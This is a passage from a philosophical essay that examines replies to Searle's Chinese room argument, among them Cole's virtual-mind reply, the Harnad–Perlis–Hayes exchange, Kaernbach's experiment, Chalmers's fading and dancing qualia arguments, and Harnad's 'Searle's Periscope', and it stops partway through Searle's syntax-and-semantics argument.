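Suppose the operator is a six-foot Californian who had toast this morning and has no strong views on Chinese history. Someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" The operator follows his rules and passes out an answer that gives a height of one metre sixty. The answer to "Where do you live?" is Chengdu, and the answer to "What did you have for breakfast?" is rice porridge. The answer to a question about Mao is a guarded paragraph about what happened to a grandfather.

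None of this is true of the operator, and he doesn't believe any of it. He isn't lying either, since he doesn't know what he has been asked. If he had eaten eggs instead of toast, the answer would still have been porridge. Anyone else who followed the rules would produce the same answers, but altering the stored information about Chengdu would change them. Cole says the operator's traits are causally inert in producing the answers, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes an exception for his industriousness.

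So if the answers express anyone's beliefs and memories, they don't express the operator's. Cole thinks this is also true of an electronic computer. The person who understands Chinese, if there is one, would get their beliefs and desires from the program and its database, and would be distinct from both the machine and the operator.

Someone might still say that this person is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Cole's second example addresses this. Suppose a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. It gives the answers above in Chinese, but in Korean it tells the life story of a retired ferry captain from Busan, who had soup for breakfast and says he doesn't know a word of Chinese. The Chinese speaker likewise denies knowing any Korean.

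The argument now uses the principle that if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. Any mind behind the Chinese answers understands Chinese and not Korean, and any mind behind the Korean answers understands Korean and not Chinese, so these would be two minds. But there is only one operator and one system. If both minds were identical with the system, they would be identical with each other. At most one of them could be the system, and since nothing favours the woman from Chengdu over the ferry captain, it seems that neither is. The same reasoning shows that they can't both be the operator, who in any case speaks only English.

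The weak point is the step from two sets of answers to two minds. A bilingual actor could play both parts, denying in each language that she knew the other, and we would not conclude that she had two minds. Her own beliefs, including the belief that she is acting, underlie both performances. Whether anything similar is true of the program depends on how it works. If it keeps the two sets of memories apart and has no further point of view from which it uses them, the comparison with an actor fails. If it has one store of beliefs and chooses what to reveal in each language, there may be only one mind, which speaks both languages and misleads its questioners. Cole's argument therefore needs his condition that the program be "suitably structured".

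Nobody in the room ate porridge for breakfast or grew up in Chengdu, so if the program creates a person, most of what she seems to remember never happened. That doesn't count against Cole, because false memories must also belong to someone. But it does make it tempting to read the woman from Chengdu as a fictional character. A novelist can give a character a height, a breakfast and a grandfather, and the character is not the novelist, but nobody concludes from this that the character has a mind. Similarly, the comparison with video games shows how a character can differ from the console, but a game character who "understands Chinese" doesn't really understand anything.

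Cole's conclusion is conditional, and it survives these doubts if stated carefully. If running the program creates understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than the operator. This doesn't show that the program creates any understanding, or that minds in general are patterns of organisation rather than particular physical things, though Cole does think minds and persons are more abstract than the systems that realise them. Since Searle's evidence is that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, the conditional is enough to block his inference. Rapaport's *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons* (1990) was broadly sympathetic to Cole's arguments.

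### Asking the right person

Searle's scenario includes questions in English, and Cole uses them too. If people outside submit questions in both languages, they seem to be corresponding with two individuals: Searle, who answers in English about himself, and a Chinese speaker with a different history.

In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger Zinbiel gives the room separate slots for English and Chinese. After a long exchange in Chinese about hamburgers, someone posts a question through the English slot, asking whether the operator knows what they have been discussing. The operator writes back that he had suspected the thing was a language program, and asks whether it was Chinese. He works out this answer himself, without consulting the rulebook. When someone posts the same question in Chinese, he uses the rulebook, and the answer is "Of course I know."

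Zinbiel concludes that Searle judges one cognitive system by using another as a proxy. A sensible operator would say he couldn't judge, because following the program one step at a time is like reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time. He would suggest translating the question into Chinese and asking the room.

This shows well where the judgment that "nobody understands" gets made, but asking the room won't settle the matter. Searle designed the program to give the answers a Chinese speaker would give, so it would produce "Of course I know" whether or not anyone knew. We trust the operator when he tells us about himself because he is a human being and we know what his words mean. We have no similar reason to trust the Chinese answer unless we have already decided that someone is there to give it.

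### Harnad's tea leaves

Stevan Harnad thinks that supporters of virtual minds have made this decision without noticing. In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (1990), he describes people who project an interpretation onto something such as tea leaves or a dream. When someone challenges them to justify it, they only read off more of the same interpretation. Applied to Cole's example, the complaint would be that we read the symbols as an answer about breakfast, then cite that answer as a sign that somebody remembers breakfast.

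Harnad argued the point against the computer scientist Donald Perlis in an electronic discussion with Patrick Hayes and Ned Block, published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). Perlis had extended Maudlin's remark to the internalised room. He argued that Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces another mind one level up by doing the low-level work. This second mind, which Perlis named Virtual Jah-Sur, would know that the sounds coming out of Searle's mouth were Mandarin words, while Searle would know only that he was following instructions to make odd noises.

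Harnad called such scenarios science fiction. He said that multiple personality usually results from things like early sexual abuse, and that nobody has acquired a second personality by memorising symbols and rules. He asked whether a virtual mind inside him understands the mathematics he does by rote without understanding it. He also argued that if we give up the distinction between understanding and merely being interpretable as understanding, we should give up the distinction between real and simulated fires too.

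Perlis could accept most of this. He agreed that computationalism is implausible from many perspectives, and he was not trying to prove that there is a virtual mind. He objected that Searle claims to have ruled out such a mind but gives no argument for doing so. Computationalists can answer no to Harnad's question about the mathematics, since few of them would say that every calculation has its own mind. They claim only that some program would create one.

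The tea leaves are not a perfect comparison either. We can read almost anything into tea leaves, but the room's answers have to make sense together and keep making sense when somebody asks a new question. Harnad accepts this difference. He says that the symbols in the room could be given a systematic interpretation, unlike a stone or a thermostat, but he denies that this amounts to having a mind. That seems a fair objection to anyone who infers a mind from the answers alone, but it doesn't show that there is no mind. Comparing the room to a simulated fire doesn't help to decide the question, because a simulated fire burns nothing while a simulated calculation gives a real sum, and the parties disagree about which of these understanding resembles.

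Perlis preferred a comparison with chess. His operator resembles the one who ran Turing's paper machine, except that the rules deal only with patterns of dots and commands for a motor. Perlis thought nobody would deny that chess was being played, though not by the operator in any interesting sense. Harnad denied it, arguing that chess needs a player and "there is nobody home". Most of us would probably side with Perlis about chess, but we can do so because we call something chess without asking whether anyone understands it. The example therefore isn't enough to show that there is a virtual mind.

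### Is the program running at all?

Hayes agreed with Perlis that Searle's argument fails but thought the room contains no second mind, because the man is not really running the program. A computer's instructions cause it to change state, whereas the man reads his rules and decides to follow them, and he can stop whenever he likes. Hayes compared him to a programmer who checks code by working through it on paper, which Hayes thought only simulates running it.

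Hayes allowed that the rules might become so deeply embedded in the man that they took control of him. Then the program would be running, but we should also expect the man to be in something like a trance, with the Chinese speaker using his mouth and ears. Hayes wondered whether this speaker, if asked in Chinese what was in its left trouser pocket, would deny all knowledge of trousers, or whether the man's hand would reach down to check without his knowing why.

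The question shows how much Searle leaves out by keeping the conversation on paper, but the man doesn't need to be in a trance to run a program. Perlis pointed out that an ordinary computer can interrupt one program to work on another, and we don't then say the first was never running. Block added, in Hayes and colleagues, that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that follows them. Hayes wants an account that mentions only physical causes, so that we don't explain one mind by another. That may be a reasonable demand on a theory of how minds arise, but the man meets the ordinary condition for implementing a program, which doesn't include it.

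### A disembodied understanding

Roger Penrose, who also has other reasons for believing that computation can't account for consciousness, argued against the virtual mind reply in 2002. He imagines a room the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it very implausible that carrying out the program comes with "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't affect the consciousness of the person carrying it out.

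"Disembodied" is a little unfair. Those who give the virtual mind reply accept that the mind depends on the people and their paper, and would cease if they stopped work. They deny only that it is identical with any of them. David Chalmers, for example, wrote in 1996 of two mental systems realised in the same physical space, and described the operator as a kind of demon whose only role is to keep the causal process going.

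Penrose's other complaint is that the understanding would leave each person's consciousness untouched. This is true, but it is what we should expect if the reply is correct. In 1984 Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, including squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbours. He thought such neurons would find it implausible that together they produced a mind that understood English. If they all thought only in Chinese, their ignorance of English would not show that Cole was ignorant of it. An inhabitant of Penrose's India is in much the same position, and would be even less likely than Searle's operator to notice what the whole process was doing.

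Cole's neuron example doesn't make it likely that India would understand Chinese. We know the neurons would be wrong about Cole because he understands English, but we don't know who is wrong in Penrose's case. Someone may still find a mind made of millions of clerks incredible, but the clerks' failure to notice it doesn't support that judgment.

### Kaernbach's experiment

Christian Kaernbach tested the virtual mind theory empirically in 2005, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his results as negative. His participants learned the rules of a finite algebraic field, a limited set of numbers that you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving the set. The numbers from 0 to 4 form one such field if counting on from 4 takes you back to 0, so that 3 plus 4 is 2. If we write A for 0, B for 1 and so on, this sum becomes the rule that D and E give C.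 A person can learn to apply such rules without realising that they involve arithmetic.

Kaernbach's participants saw letters in place of numbers throughout. They began with the rules in a table and ended up knowing them by heart, much as Searle's man goes from consulting the rulebook to internalising the room. Those who had not been told what the letters meant mastered the rules but did not report any knowledge of the meaning. Kaernbach then looked for knowledge they might have but be unable to report by comparing the pattern of their reaction times with that of an informed group, presumably because people who were doing arithmetic without knowing it should be slow and fast on the same problems as people who knew.

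The two patterns correlated quite highly, but Kaernbach traced the correlation to memory load (how much a participant had to keep in mind) and response priming (when something earlier makes a particular response quicker). Both can affect someone who treats the letters as meaningless shapes. He found no sign that participants tacitly knew what the task was about.

It is hard to see how this could count against the virtual mind reply. Cole's argument concerns a program whose answers seem to express memories, opinions and a personality. A few rules for combining letters express none of these, so a supporter of the reply would not expect them to create a mind. Using more participants would not help, because the problem is what they learned.

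Even with a much richer program, reaction times would be a doubtful test. Any tacit knowledge in a participant's brain would belong to the participant, and according to the virtual mind reply, the operator has none. If Kaernbach had found such knowledge, the result would have been more awkward for Searle than for Cole, because Searle says that the man learns nothing of what the symbols mean.

On the computational view, the steps in the rule-following produce the virtual mind, so we should expect those steps to explain the delays. This holds even if the delays belong to the whole process and could therefore reveal something about the virtual mind as well. Similarly, the speed at which signals pass between my neurons helps to explain how quickly I can add 3 and 4, and I still understand addition. Kaernbach's result modestly supports the premise, which almost everyone had already granted Searle,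 that a person can learn to apply a set of rules by heart without finding out what the symbols mean.

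## Can the scenario be turned into an argument for computationalism?

Most of Searle's critics say only that he has not refuted computationalism, but some say that his thought experiment supports it. They could mean several things by this, some of which would not help a computationalist much.

The weakest claim is that the Chinese room fails to refute computationalism. A stronger claim is that the room shows that a mind need not be the same thing as whatever implements it. The strongest is that the room gives us a reason to think that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Someone could accept the first two claims and still believe that no program could produce understanding.

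In *Arguing with the Chinese Room*, DeBellis defends only the weakest claim, that Searle has shown at most that a system could pass the Turing test without understanding, not that every system that passes it lacks understanding. He adds his own example of a computer that looks up the closest match in a vast table of Chinese stories, questions and answers. He says nobody in AI would think this machine had any bearing on how to get a computer to understand language.

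This is a little unfair to Searle. He says that he could run any program and still not understand Chinese, so his case does not rest on one badly chosen program. Copeland's objection that the man's ignorance doesn't entail the system's ignorance is stronger, because it applies whatever program the man runs. But neither objection gives any reason to think that something in the room does understand.

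### From distinct minds to functionalism

David Cole, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Chinese room, uses the scenario to argue for a view that sounds a lot like functionalism. His example of answers in Chinese and Korean is meant to show that any mind the program created would be distinct from both the operator and the whole system. If so, he thinks, minds in general are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

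Cole also has an argument for this conclusion that doesn't depend on the Chinese room. Some computers weigh six pounds and have stereo speakers, so if a computer literally were a mind, as Searle's description of strong AI has it, some minds would too. But it seems wrong to say that a person's mind weighs 150 pounds, even if she does. Cole therefore thinks it is more natural to say that a computer might produce a mind than that it might be one. Several minds could then share a body, and one mind could have a succession of bodies.

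Cole's claim about the room is only conditional, so it does not support functionalism by itself. To conclude that there actually is a second mind, we would have to add the premise that running the program creates understanding, which Searle denies. We could take that premise from computationalism, but then we would be assuming the theory in order to support it.

Even if there is a second mind in the room, its distinctness wouldn't show that functionalism is true. Digestion is not the same thing as a stomach, but we can't digest a hamburger by writing down the states of a stomach on slips of paper. So a process can be distinct from the organ that carries it out and still depend on what the organ is like. Searle could say the same about minds and brains. Dualists who believe in immaterial souls also think that minds are distinct from bodies, and few dualists are functionalists.

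A second mind in the room would strongly support computationalism because the program had produced it, not because it was distinct from the operator. Cole's argument is more useful as a defence of computationalism than as an argument for it. It gives computationalists a consistent answer to the question of who would understand Chinese, which matters if someone has rejected their view because the only candidates seemed to be a man who denies understanding it and a pile of paper.

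### Turning the argument on brains

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that Searle's reasoning could be turned around to show that human brains don't understand anything either, because they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters and by other mechanisms that have no meaning in themselves. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who draw heavily on neuroscience, similarly wrote that none of their neurons understands English, although the whole brain does.

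We can put the reasoning about brains as follows.

1. Nothing that carries out the steps of the process in my brain understands English.
2. If nothing that carries out the steps of a process understands a language, the process does not produce an understanding of that language.
3. Therefore the process in my brain does not produce an understanding of English.

The conclusion is false and the first premise is true, so the second premise must be false. But Searle seems to need something like the second premise to infer from the man's ignorance that nobody in the room understands Chinese.

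Cole imagines that his neurons are conscious and doubt that together they could produce an understanding of English. They are as aware of their work as the man in the room is of his, but they are wrong, because Cole does understand English. Making the neurons conscious removes a difference that a defender of Searle might point to, which is that the man would presumably notice if he began to understand Chinese, whereas an ordinary neuron can't notice anything. Cole suggests that we shouldn't trust the intuitions of whatever implements a mind about whether there is a mind there.

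Searle could accept the example and still reject the comparison with the room. He holds that lower-level processes in the brain cause conscious states, which are higher-level features of the brain, so he agrees that a brain can understand what none of its neurons understands. He would say that neurons have the causal powers to produce understanding, while the man and his paper do not. That position is consistent, but it now depends on the claim about causal powers. If a conscious neuron's ignorance is no evidence about what the brain understands, Searle needs a further reason to treat the man's ignorance as evidence about the room.

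Kurzweil's turnaround is therefore a good objection to Searle's inference, but it is not a reason to believe the opposite of his conclusion. If I say that 7 is prime because it is odd, you can point out that by the same reasoning 9 would be prime. That shows my reason is bad, but 7 is still prime. Similarly, the room may understand nothing even if Searle's argument for that is bad.

Even so, the turnaround could reasonably make someone more favourable to computationalism. Suppose their only objection was that understanding can't come from parts that have none. Brains show that it can, so they should drop the objection. How likely they should then find computationalism depends on their other evidence, and the Chinese room adds nothing to that evidence.

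Kurzweil himself wanted to show more than this. He pointed out that a realistic room would have to be enormous, and asked who could say that a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain were not conscious as a whole. Here he was only inviting us to keep an open mind. His positive claim was that the system would certainly know Chinese, but this follows from the simulation only if we already accept that whatever reproduces the workings or the conversation of a Chinese speaker knows Chinese.

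### Judging the room by its answers

Some writers say Searle's story supports the view he was attacking. *Reversing the Chinese Room*, a 2022 blog post, calls the room "a very good argument for emergent qualities", which are qualities that a whole has but its parts lack. It argues that the person and the book together understand Chinese though neither does alone, just as a brain can speak a language though no single neuron can. The post concludes that computers can think and feel.

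Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's and that the man doesn't understand them. He doesn't stipulate that the two together understand Chinese. To conclude that they have an emergent understanding of it, we need another premise, which the post supplies. It argues that we perceive only physical things such as light and sound, so we never see another person's happiness, only that they look and sound happy. If something mimics happiness perfectly, we will never find evidence that it isn't happy, so we have to assume that it is. The post applies the same reasoning to understanding Chinese.

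We judge other people by what they say and do, but it doesn't follow that understanding is only saying and doing the right things, or that we must ignore other evidence. If I found out that a friend's replies to my letters had come from a sheet of ready-made answers, I would change my mind about whether he had understood them. In the Chinese room we can look inside, and we find a man following rules for symbols he can't read. Searle grants that it would be reasonable to credit a robot with understanding if it behaved just like a human being and we knew nothing about how it worked, but he thinks we should stop once we learn that it is only running a program. He may be wrong about that, but the robot's behaviour alone doesn't show that he is.

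The added premise also supports behaviourism rather than computationalism, and a behaviourist need not hold that minds have anything to do with computation. If appearing to understand is enough, then DeBellis's table of stories and answers would understand Chinese too, provided it was large enough to fool everyone. Many computationalists would deny this, because they think it matters how a system arrives at its answers.

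Kurzweil relies on much the same premise when he says that a system that appears able to understand Chinese would have to understand it. The economist Alex Tabarrok also holds that the room thinks. A computationalist who wants to use the room as evidence needs a reason other than the quality of its answers to believe that it understands Chinese.

### One neuron at a time

The best candidate for such a reason starts with a brain that we already know understands Chinese and changes it in small steps into a kind of Chinese room. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the first part of this change in his 1980 comment on Searle. He imagined replacing more and more of your brain cells with circuit chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. You would presumably go on talking just as you do now, but Pylyshyn thought that on Searle's view you would "eventually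 stop meaning anything by it." He took this as a reason to doubt Searle's view.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the idea to the Chinese room with a story about a man called Otto, whose neurons are failing one by one. Let us add that he is a native speaker of Chinese. When the first neuron fails, surgeons put an artificial one next to it and wire it to the same neighbours. Whenever those neighbours stimulate the artificial neuron, a light goes on in the room where Searle is sitting. Searle follows his program and operates valves and switches, and a radio signal then makes the artificial neuron release its neurotransmitters. Searle and Otto don't know about each other.

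If Searle is quick and accurate enough, the rest of Otto's brain will behave as it would have if the neuron had stayed healthy. Otto will keep talking about hamburgers in fluent Chinese. As Otto's disease gets worse, Searle takes over a second neuron, then a thousand, and eventually all of them. Searle is then doing everything Otto's neurons used to do, but he still knows no Chinese.

Otto understood Chinese at the beginning. It is hard to believe that he stopped when Searle took over one particular neuron, since no one, including Otto, would have noticed anything. But if he never stopped, he still understands Chinese at the end, when Searle is running Otto's whole brain by following a program. This would be real support for computationalism, because we assume at the start only that Otto understands his own language, not that programs can produce understanding.

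In 1984, Cole and Richard Foelber used a series like this to argue that a mind could pass, neuron by neuron, from a material implementation to an immaterial one. Their example shows how much the argument depends on function. If it works at all, it works for any replacement that does a neuron's job, whether that is a chip, a clerk with a radio or something immaterial.

We should be suspicious of arguments that proceed by small steps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but a single grain is not a heap. Understanding comes in degrees, as Searle agrees, so Otto's Chinese could perhaps fade away with no last moment at which he understood it. To rule this out, we need some reason to think that the cases in the middle of the series couldn't be cases of partial understanding.

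### Fading experiences

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, offers a reason that concerns conscious experience. Qualia are what experiences are like for the person who has them, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same kind of experiences. He uses "functional organisation" to mean the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts: how many parts there are, what states each can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on the inputs.

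Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He then imagines a series of cases in which more and more of his neurons are replaced with silicon chips, ending in a robot with the same organisation. If the robot experiences nothing, experience must either vanish suddenly somewhere in the series or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would eliminate a whole field of experience, and we could switch the experience on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers finds this very implausible because we know of no other sudden breaks of this kind in the laws of nature.

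If experience fades, someone must be partway through the change, and Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe sees a pale pink but exclaims about the bright red uniforms. He feels only a slight twinge in his head but complains that it is throbbing. He is awake, attentive and as rational as Chalmers, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Some blind people deny that they are blind, but their ability to form beliefs is damaged, and Joe's is not. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experiences are as vivid as he says, and therefore that the robot's are too. He answers the comparison with heaps by allowing that experience might change by degrees, but arguing that the cases in between would be too strange to believe in.

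Chalmers supports this with a second thought experiment. Suppose silicon gave us different experiences, so that the robot saw blue where Chalmers sees red. Somewhere in the series there would be two systems that differed in at most a tenth of their parts but had noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install a silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head as a spare circuit with a switch. Each time they flipped the switch, his experience of an apple would change between red and blue, and he would notice nothing. He calls these dancing qualia, and he finds them even harder to believe in than Joe.

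Chalmers suggests that we could in principle carry out the switch experiment. He would report that the apple had stayed red, and he thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But it seems to be weak evidence, because the spare circuit has the same effects on the rest of his brain as the original, so he would make the same report whether or not his experience had changed. The case against dancing qualia therefore has to rest on how unlikely it is that an attentive person would miss such a change. Chalmers acknowledges that his arguments are about plausibility and do not prove the principle.

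### What Searle thought would happen to the patient

Searle considered gradual replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage that Chalmers quotes. He describes a patient whose conscious experience shrinks as silicon replaces the brain, although their behaviour stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, beyond their control, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually no consciousness is left, and no observer can tell. Searle also suggests that the patient might instead slowly become paralysed.

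Searle put these forward as possibilities, not predictions. In his Scientific American (1990) article he allowed that silicon chips might be able to think, but said we do not yet know. In *Minds, brains, and programs* he insisted that anything that produces intentionality, the property of being about something, must have causal powers equal to the brain's. In his view, then, a chip might pass on the right signals and still lack the power to produce a mind. If a patient with a silicon brain still understood Chinese, Searle could say that silicon turned out to have the right powers, and that the program alone would not have been enough.

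This answer becomes harder to defend as the series goes on. Silicon might have special powers that we haven't discovered, but it would be odd if paper and radio signals had them too. So Searle would probably say that at least some of Otto's understanding disappears as the operator takes over, and he would then need to explain what this would be like for Otto.

Unlike Joe, who believes that he sees bright red, Searle's patient knows that they are going blind but can't make their voice say so. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the patient's head for this knowledge to be. The remaining neurons fire exactly as they would if the patient were calmly looking at a red object, and Searle presumably doesn't think that the new horror is in the silicon. Unless beliefs can change independently of what goes on in the brain, the patient can't be thinking "I'm going blind" while every neuron behaves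 as usual.

I think Chalmers is right about this. Searle might say that a smaller amount of living tissue could support different thoughts from the whole brain, even if each remaining cell fired as before. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those thoughts were a fitting and well-informed reaction to the operation.

Searle had a reason to prefer the trapped patient to Joe, because the Chinese room argument relies on the man in the room being able to tell whether he understands Chinese. If a rational person could be as wrong about his own mind as Joe is, we might wonder whether the man in the room could be wrong too. Searle preserves this kind of self-knowledge by letting the patient know the truth, but then nothing the patient says or does can reflect it.

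Searle has a better way out. He can deny that Joe has all the beliefs his words express. Chalmers's description of Joe as mistaken depends on a functional account of judgment, in which Joe judges that he sees bright red because he is in a state that plays the right role. Searle rejects functional accounts of belief. He could say that as the chips replace Joe's neurons, Joe's words gradually lose their meaning and he gradually stops judging anything. Joe would then be partly a person and partly something that talks like one, rather than a rational person with false beliefs about his experience. This is close to the consequence Pylyshyn found so hard to accept, and many readers will agree with him, but it isn't contradictory.

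The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), also questions whether the argument should persuade anyone who isn't already a functionalist. He says the argument is addressed to people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness, and they have no reason to be impressed when a partly silicon person seems to find by introspection that nothing has changed. Chalmers could answer that rational conscious beings are usually right about their experiences. But all the beings we have learned this from have had ordinary brains, and the doubters want to know whether it still holds when the brain is half silicon.

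In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen takes Chalmers's argument to be the strongest we have for thinking that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of, but he argues that we can resist it without accepting that anyone's experiences fade. For example, we might try saying that there is no definite fact about whether some of the people in the series are conscious at all. Then we wouldn't have to describe a Joe who definitely sees pale pink and definitely believes he sees red.

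These replies show that the argument is not compelling, but it still seems to me to have some force. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the material has to accept one of several strange accounts of the people in the middle of the series, and a functionalist doesn't. How much this helps the functionalist depends on how strange one finds the idea that a system of paper slips might be conscious.

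### From the skull to the room

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers gets from silicon to the Chinese room by replacing the neurons with tiny demons. At first each demon does the job of one neuron. Then demons begin to take over two neurons each. Such a demon records the state of each neuron on a separate slip of paper, and updates each slip according to the signals from that neuron's neighbours and the state of the other slip. In the end there is only one demon, who dashes around the skull updating billions of slips.

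Chalmers says that the causal relations among the slips match those among the original neurons, although they now run through the demon, and that we would see the same pattern of activity if the system were sped up. He applies his fading and dancing qualia arguments at each step and concludes that the slips support the same experiences as the brain did. Since he regards the final system as a copy of the one in the Chinese room, he calls this "a positive reason" to believe that the room has conscious experiences, such as that of understanding Chinese. He extends the argument to the internalised room by having the demon gradually memorise the slips until the whole pattern is in its memory.

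This is the most serious attempt to turn Searle's scenario against him, but Chalmers has changed the scenario a lot. Searle's man started with a program like Schank's, whereas the demon's slips record the states of individual neurons. Searle did discuss a case like this in 1980, in which the man opens and closes the valves on a set of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He thought that obviously nothing there would understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he was now relying on our feeling that waterworks don't understand things, as well as on the man's ignorance. Chalmers's series of small steps is an argument against trusting that feeling, and Searle's remark about the pipes doesn't address that argument.

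One example would be enough for strong AI, so in one way it doesn't matter that the program simulates a brain. Chalmers calls the brain simulation "the thin end of the wedge," because once we accept that a man with slips of paper can support a separate mind, we can't rule out other programs just because a man could run them without understanding. But he leaves open which other programs would work. The philosopher Andy Clark, for instance, agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought that a finer-grained organisation, more like that of a neural network, might produce understanding. Someone could therefore accept everything Chalmers says about the demon and still think that nothing in the room Searle first described understood Chinese.

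The replacements support, at most, functionalism about the fine details of the brain. To reach computationalism, the argument also needs the premise that a program can capture those details. Roger Penrose would deny this, because he suspects that some physical processes in the brain are not computable. If he is right, no set of rules for updating slips of paper could do what the neurons do, and the demon's task is impossible. Chalmers's principle about organisation could still be true, but computationalism would be false.

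Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for uncomputable processes in the brain. He also considers the worry that brains vary continuously while programs move in discrete steps. He answers that biological systems are noisy, so the brain can't depend on differences smaller than the noise, and a simulation accurate to that level will have the same abilities. Its output on a given occasion may not be exactly what the brain would have produced, but the brain might have produced it if the noise had been slightly different. This seems reasonable, though it rests on facts about physics and biology that we couldn't learn from a thought experiment.

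Another question about programs is whether a simulated mind is a mind. Chalmers accepts Searle's point about simulated storms, but says that a simulation of something is the real thing exactly when being that thing depends only on functional organisation. Digestion doesn't meet this condition. If we replaced the parts of a stomach one by one with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, the result would no longer digest food. He thinks that consciousness does meet the condition, because of his arguments about fading and dancing qualia. Gradual replacement therefore doesn't establish very much by itself. The argument depends on the claim that a rational person would notice if their experience were fading, and we can't make a similar claim about stomachs.

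The operator plays almost no role in this argument. Chalmers says that a simple look-up table could do the demon's job, and he mentions the demon's consciousness only to warn us against looking for the system's experiences in the demon. His argument would be just as strong if the demon spoke fluent Chinese.

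## Why do Searle's defenders think the scenario still counts against computationalism?

The best defence of Searle depends on the operator, whom Chalmers's argument hardly needs. It comes from Stevan Harnad, who edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when it published Searle's article. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, recalls that the manuscript did not impress him. In the late 1980s he joined an online discussion group, hoping to settle the debate with his own critique, but he found the arguments against Searle there so bad that he spent months rebutting them. He finally begged Searle to read the critique and see that they were adversaries, but Searle replied that they agreed on the essential point.

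### Looking from the inside

I can tell directly whether I understand a sentence. With anyone else I have to go by what they say and do, and I could be wrong. According to Harnad's *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the only way to be sure would be to become the other body, which nobody can do.

We normally can't observe other minds directly, but computationalism seems to allow one exception. It holds that a mental state depends on the program and not on what runs it, a principle known as implementation-independence. A man following a rulebook should therefore do as well as a silicon chip. If a computer understands Chinese because of its program, Searle can run the same program and see whether he understands Chinese too. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope" because it gives us a view into another mind.

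1. If computationalism is true, anything that runs the right program understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the right program.
3. If Searle came to understand Chinese by running it, he would know.
4. He would find that he still understood no Chinese.
5. Therefore computationalism is false.

Searle inferred that the computer doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't, and the computer has nothing the man lacks. Harnad doesn't have to show that the computer has nothing extra, because computationalists already hold that differences between two machines running the same program make no difference to the mind. He concludes only that the program can't be what makes the computer understand Chinese, since Searle runs the same program and understands no Chinese. Harnad allows that the computer might still understand it for some other reason, just as a stone might.

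Several replies to the argument concede more than they seem to. Those who say that the computer has the right kind of hardware and Searle has the wrong kind give up implementation-independence. Harnad thinks that those who say no program could pass for a Chinese speaker, or that passing would prove nothing, accept Searle's conclusion on other grounds. Others suggest that Searle would be too slow to understand Chinese, because understanding appears only above a certain speed. Harnad calls this ad hoc, and it does look like a guess made to save the theory.

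Patrick Hayes attacks the second premise by claiming that the man only simulates a run of the program. In Hayes and colleagues, Harnad replied by imagining an abacus with a single bead that moves once, and asked whether it matters if a machine or a finger moves the bead. Hayes said it does, but the bead goes through the same positions either way. Harnad seems right that we should be able to say what running a program is without mentioning minds.

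The third premise assumes that understanding is conscious. Harnad thinks that the whole argument depends on this, and that Searle obscured it by talking about intentionality instead. One objection is that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it, just as we say someone "knows" a phone number if they can't recall it but their fingers can still dial it. Harnad replies that such cases are brief and occur only in beings that are otherwise conscious. Writing letters for a lifetime without any idea of what they said would be more like sleepwalking. That seems a good reason to deny that the man understands Chinese, but most of Searle's critics deny it too.

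They reject the first premise instead. Implementation-independence means that the understanding will occur wherever the program runs, but it doesn't settle whose understanding it will be. Harnad assumes that it would belong to the man, the same assumption Maudlin objected to in Searle. Critics who attribute it to the whole system or to a virtual mind don't have to claim that Searle is the wrong sort of hardware. They can say that the same Chinese speaker would be there whether Searle or a computer ran the program, and that she would be distinct from whichever one ran it.

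Searle's periscope works only if the person who carries out the program would also be the one who understands. Carrying out a process does not obviously make someone the subject of the understanding it produces. Cole imagines conscious neurons that carry out every step behind his understanding of English without being the one who understands it.

In the paper by Hayes and colleagues, Harnad asks whether Searle would understand Chinese, and whether anyone or anything else in Searle would. He answers no to both, and says that these are judgments about what is plausible. But Searle can answer only the first question by introspection, and Perlis objects that Harnad's second answer just expresses disbelief in computationalism.

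This answer to Harnad still has a drawback. If you can run the program entirely in your own head and learn nothing about whether it produces a mind, it is hard to see how anyone could ever check computationalism from the inside. A theory can be true without being checkable in that way, and we can't check from the inside that our friends have minds either. But computationalists can no longer say that their theory makes other minds easier to detect.

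### From syntax to semantics

Searle also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's report of what they understand. He set it out in *Can Computers Think?* (Searle, 1984) and gave a shorter version in Scientific American. He uses "syntax" for the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and "semantics" for what the symbols mean.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
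3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
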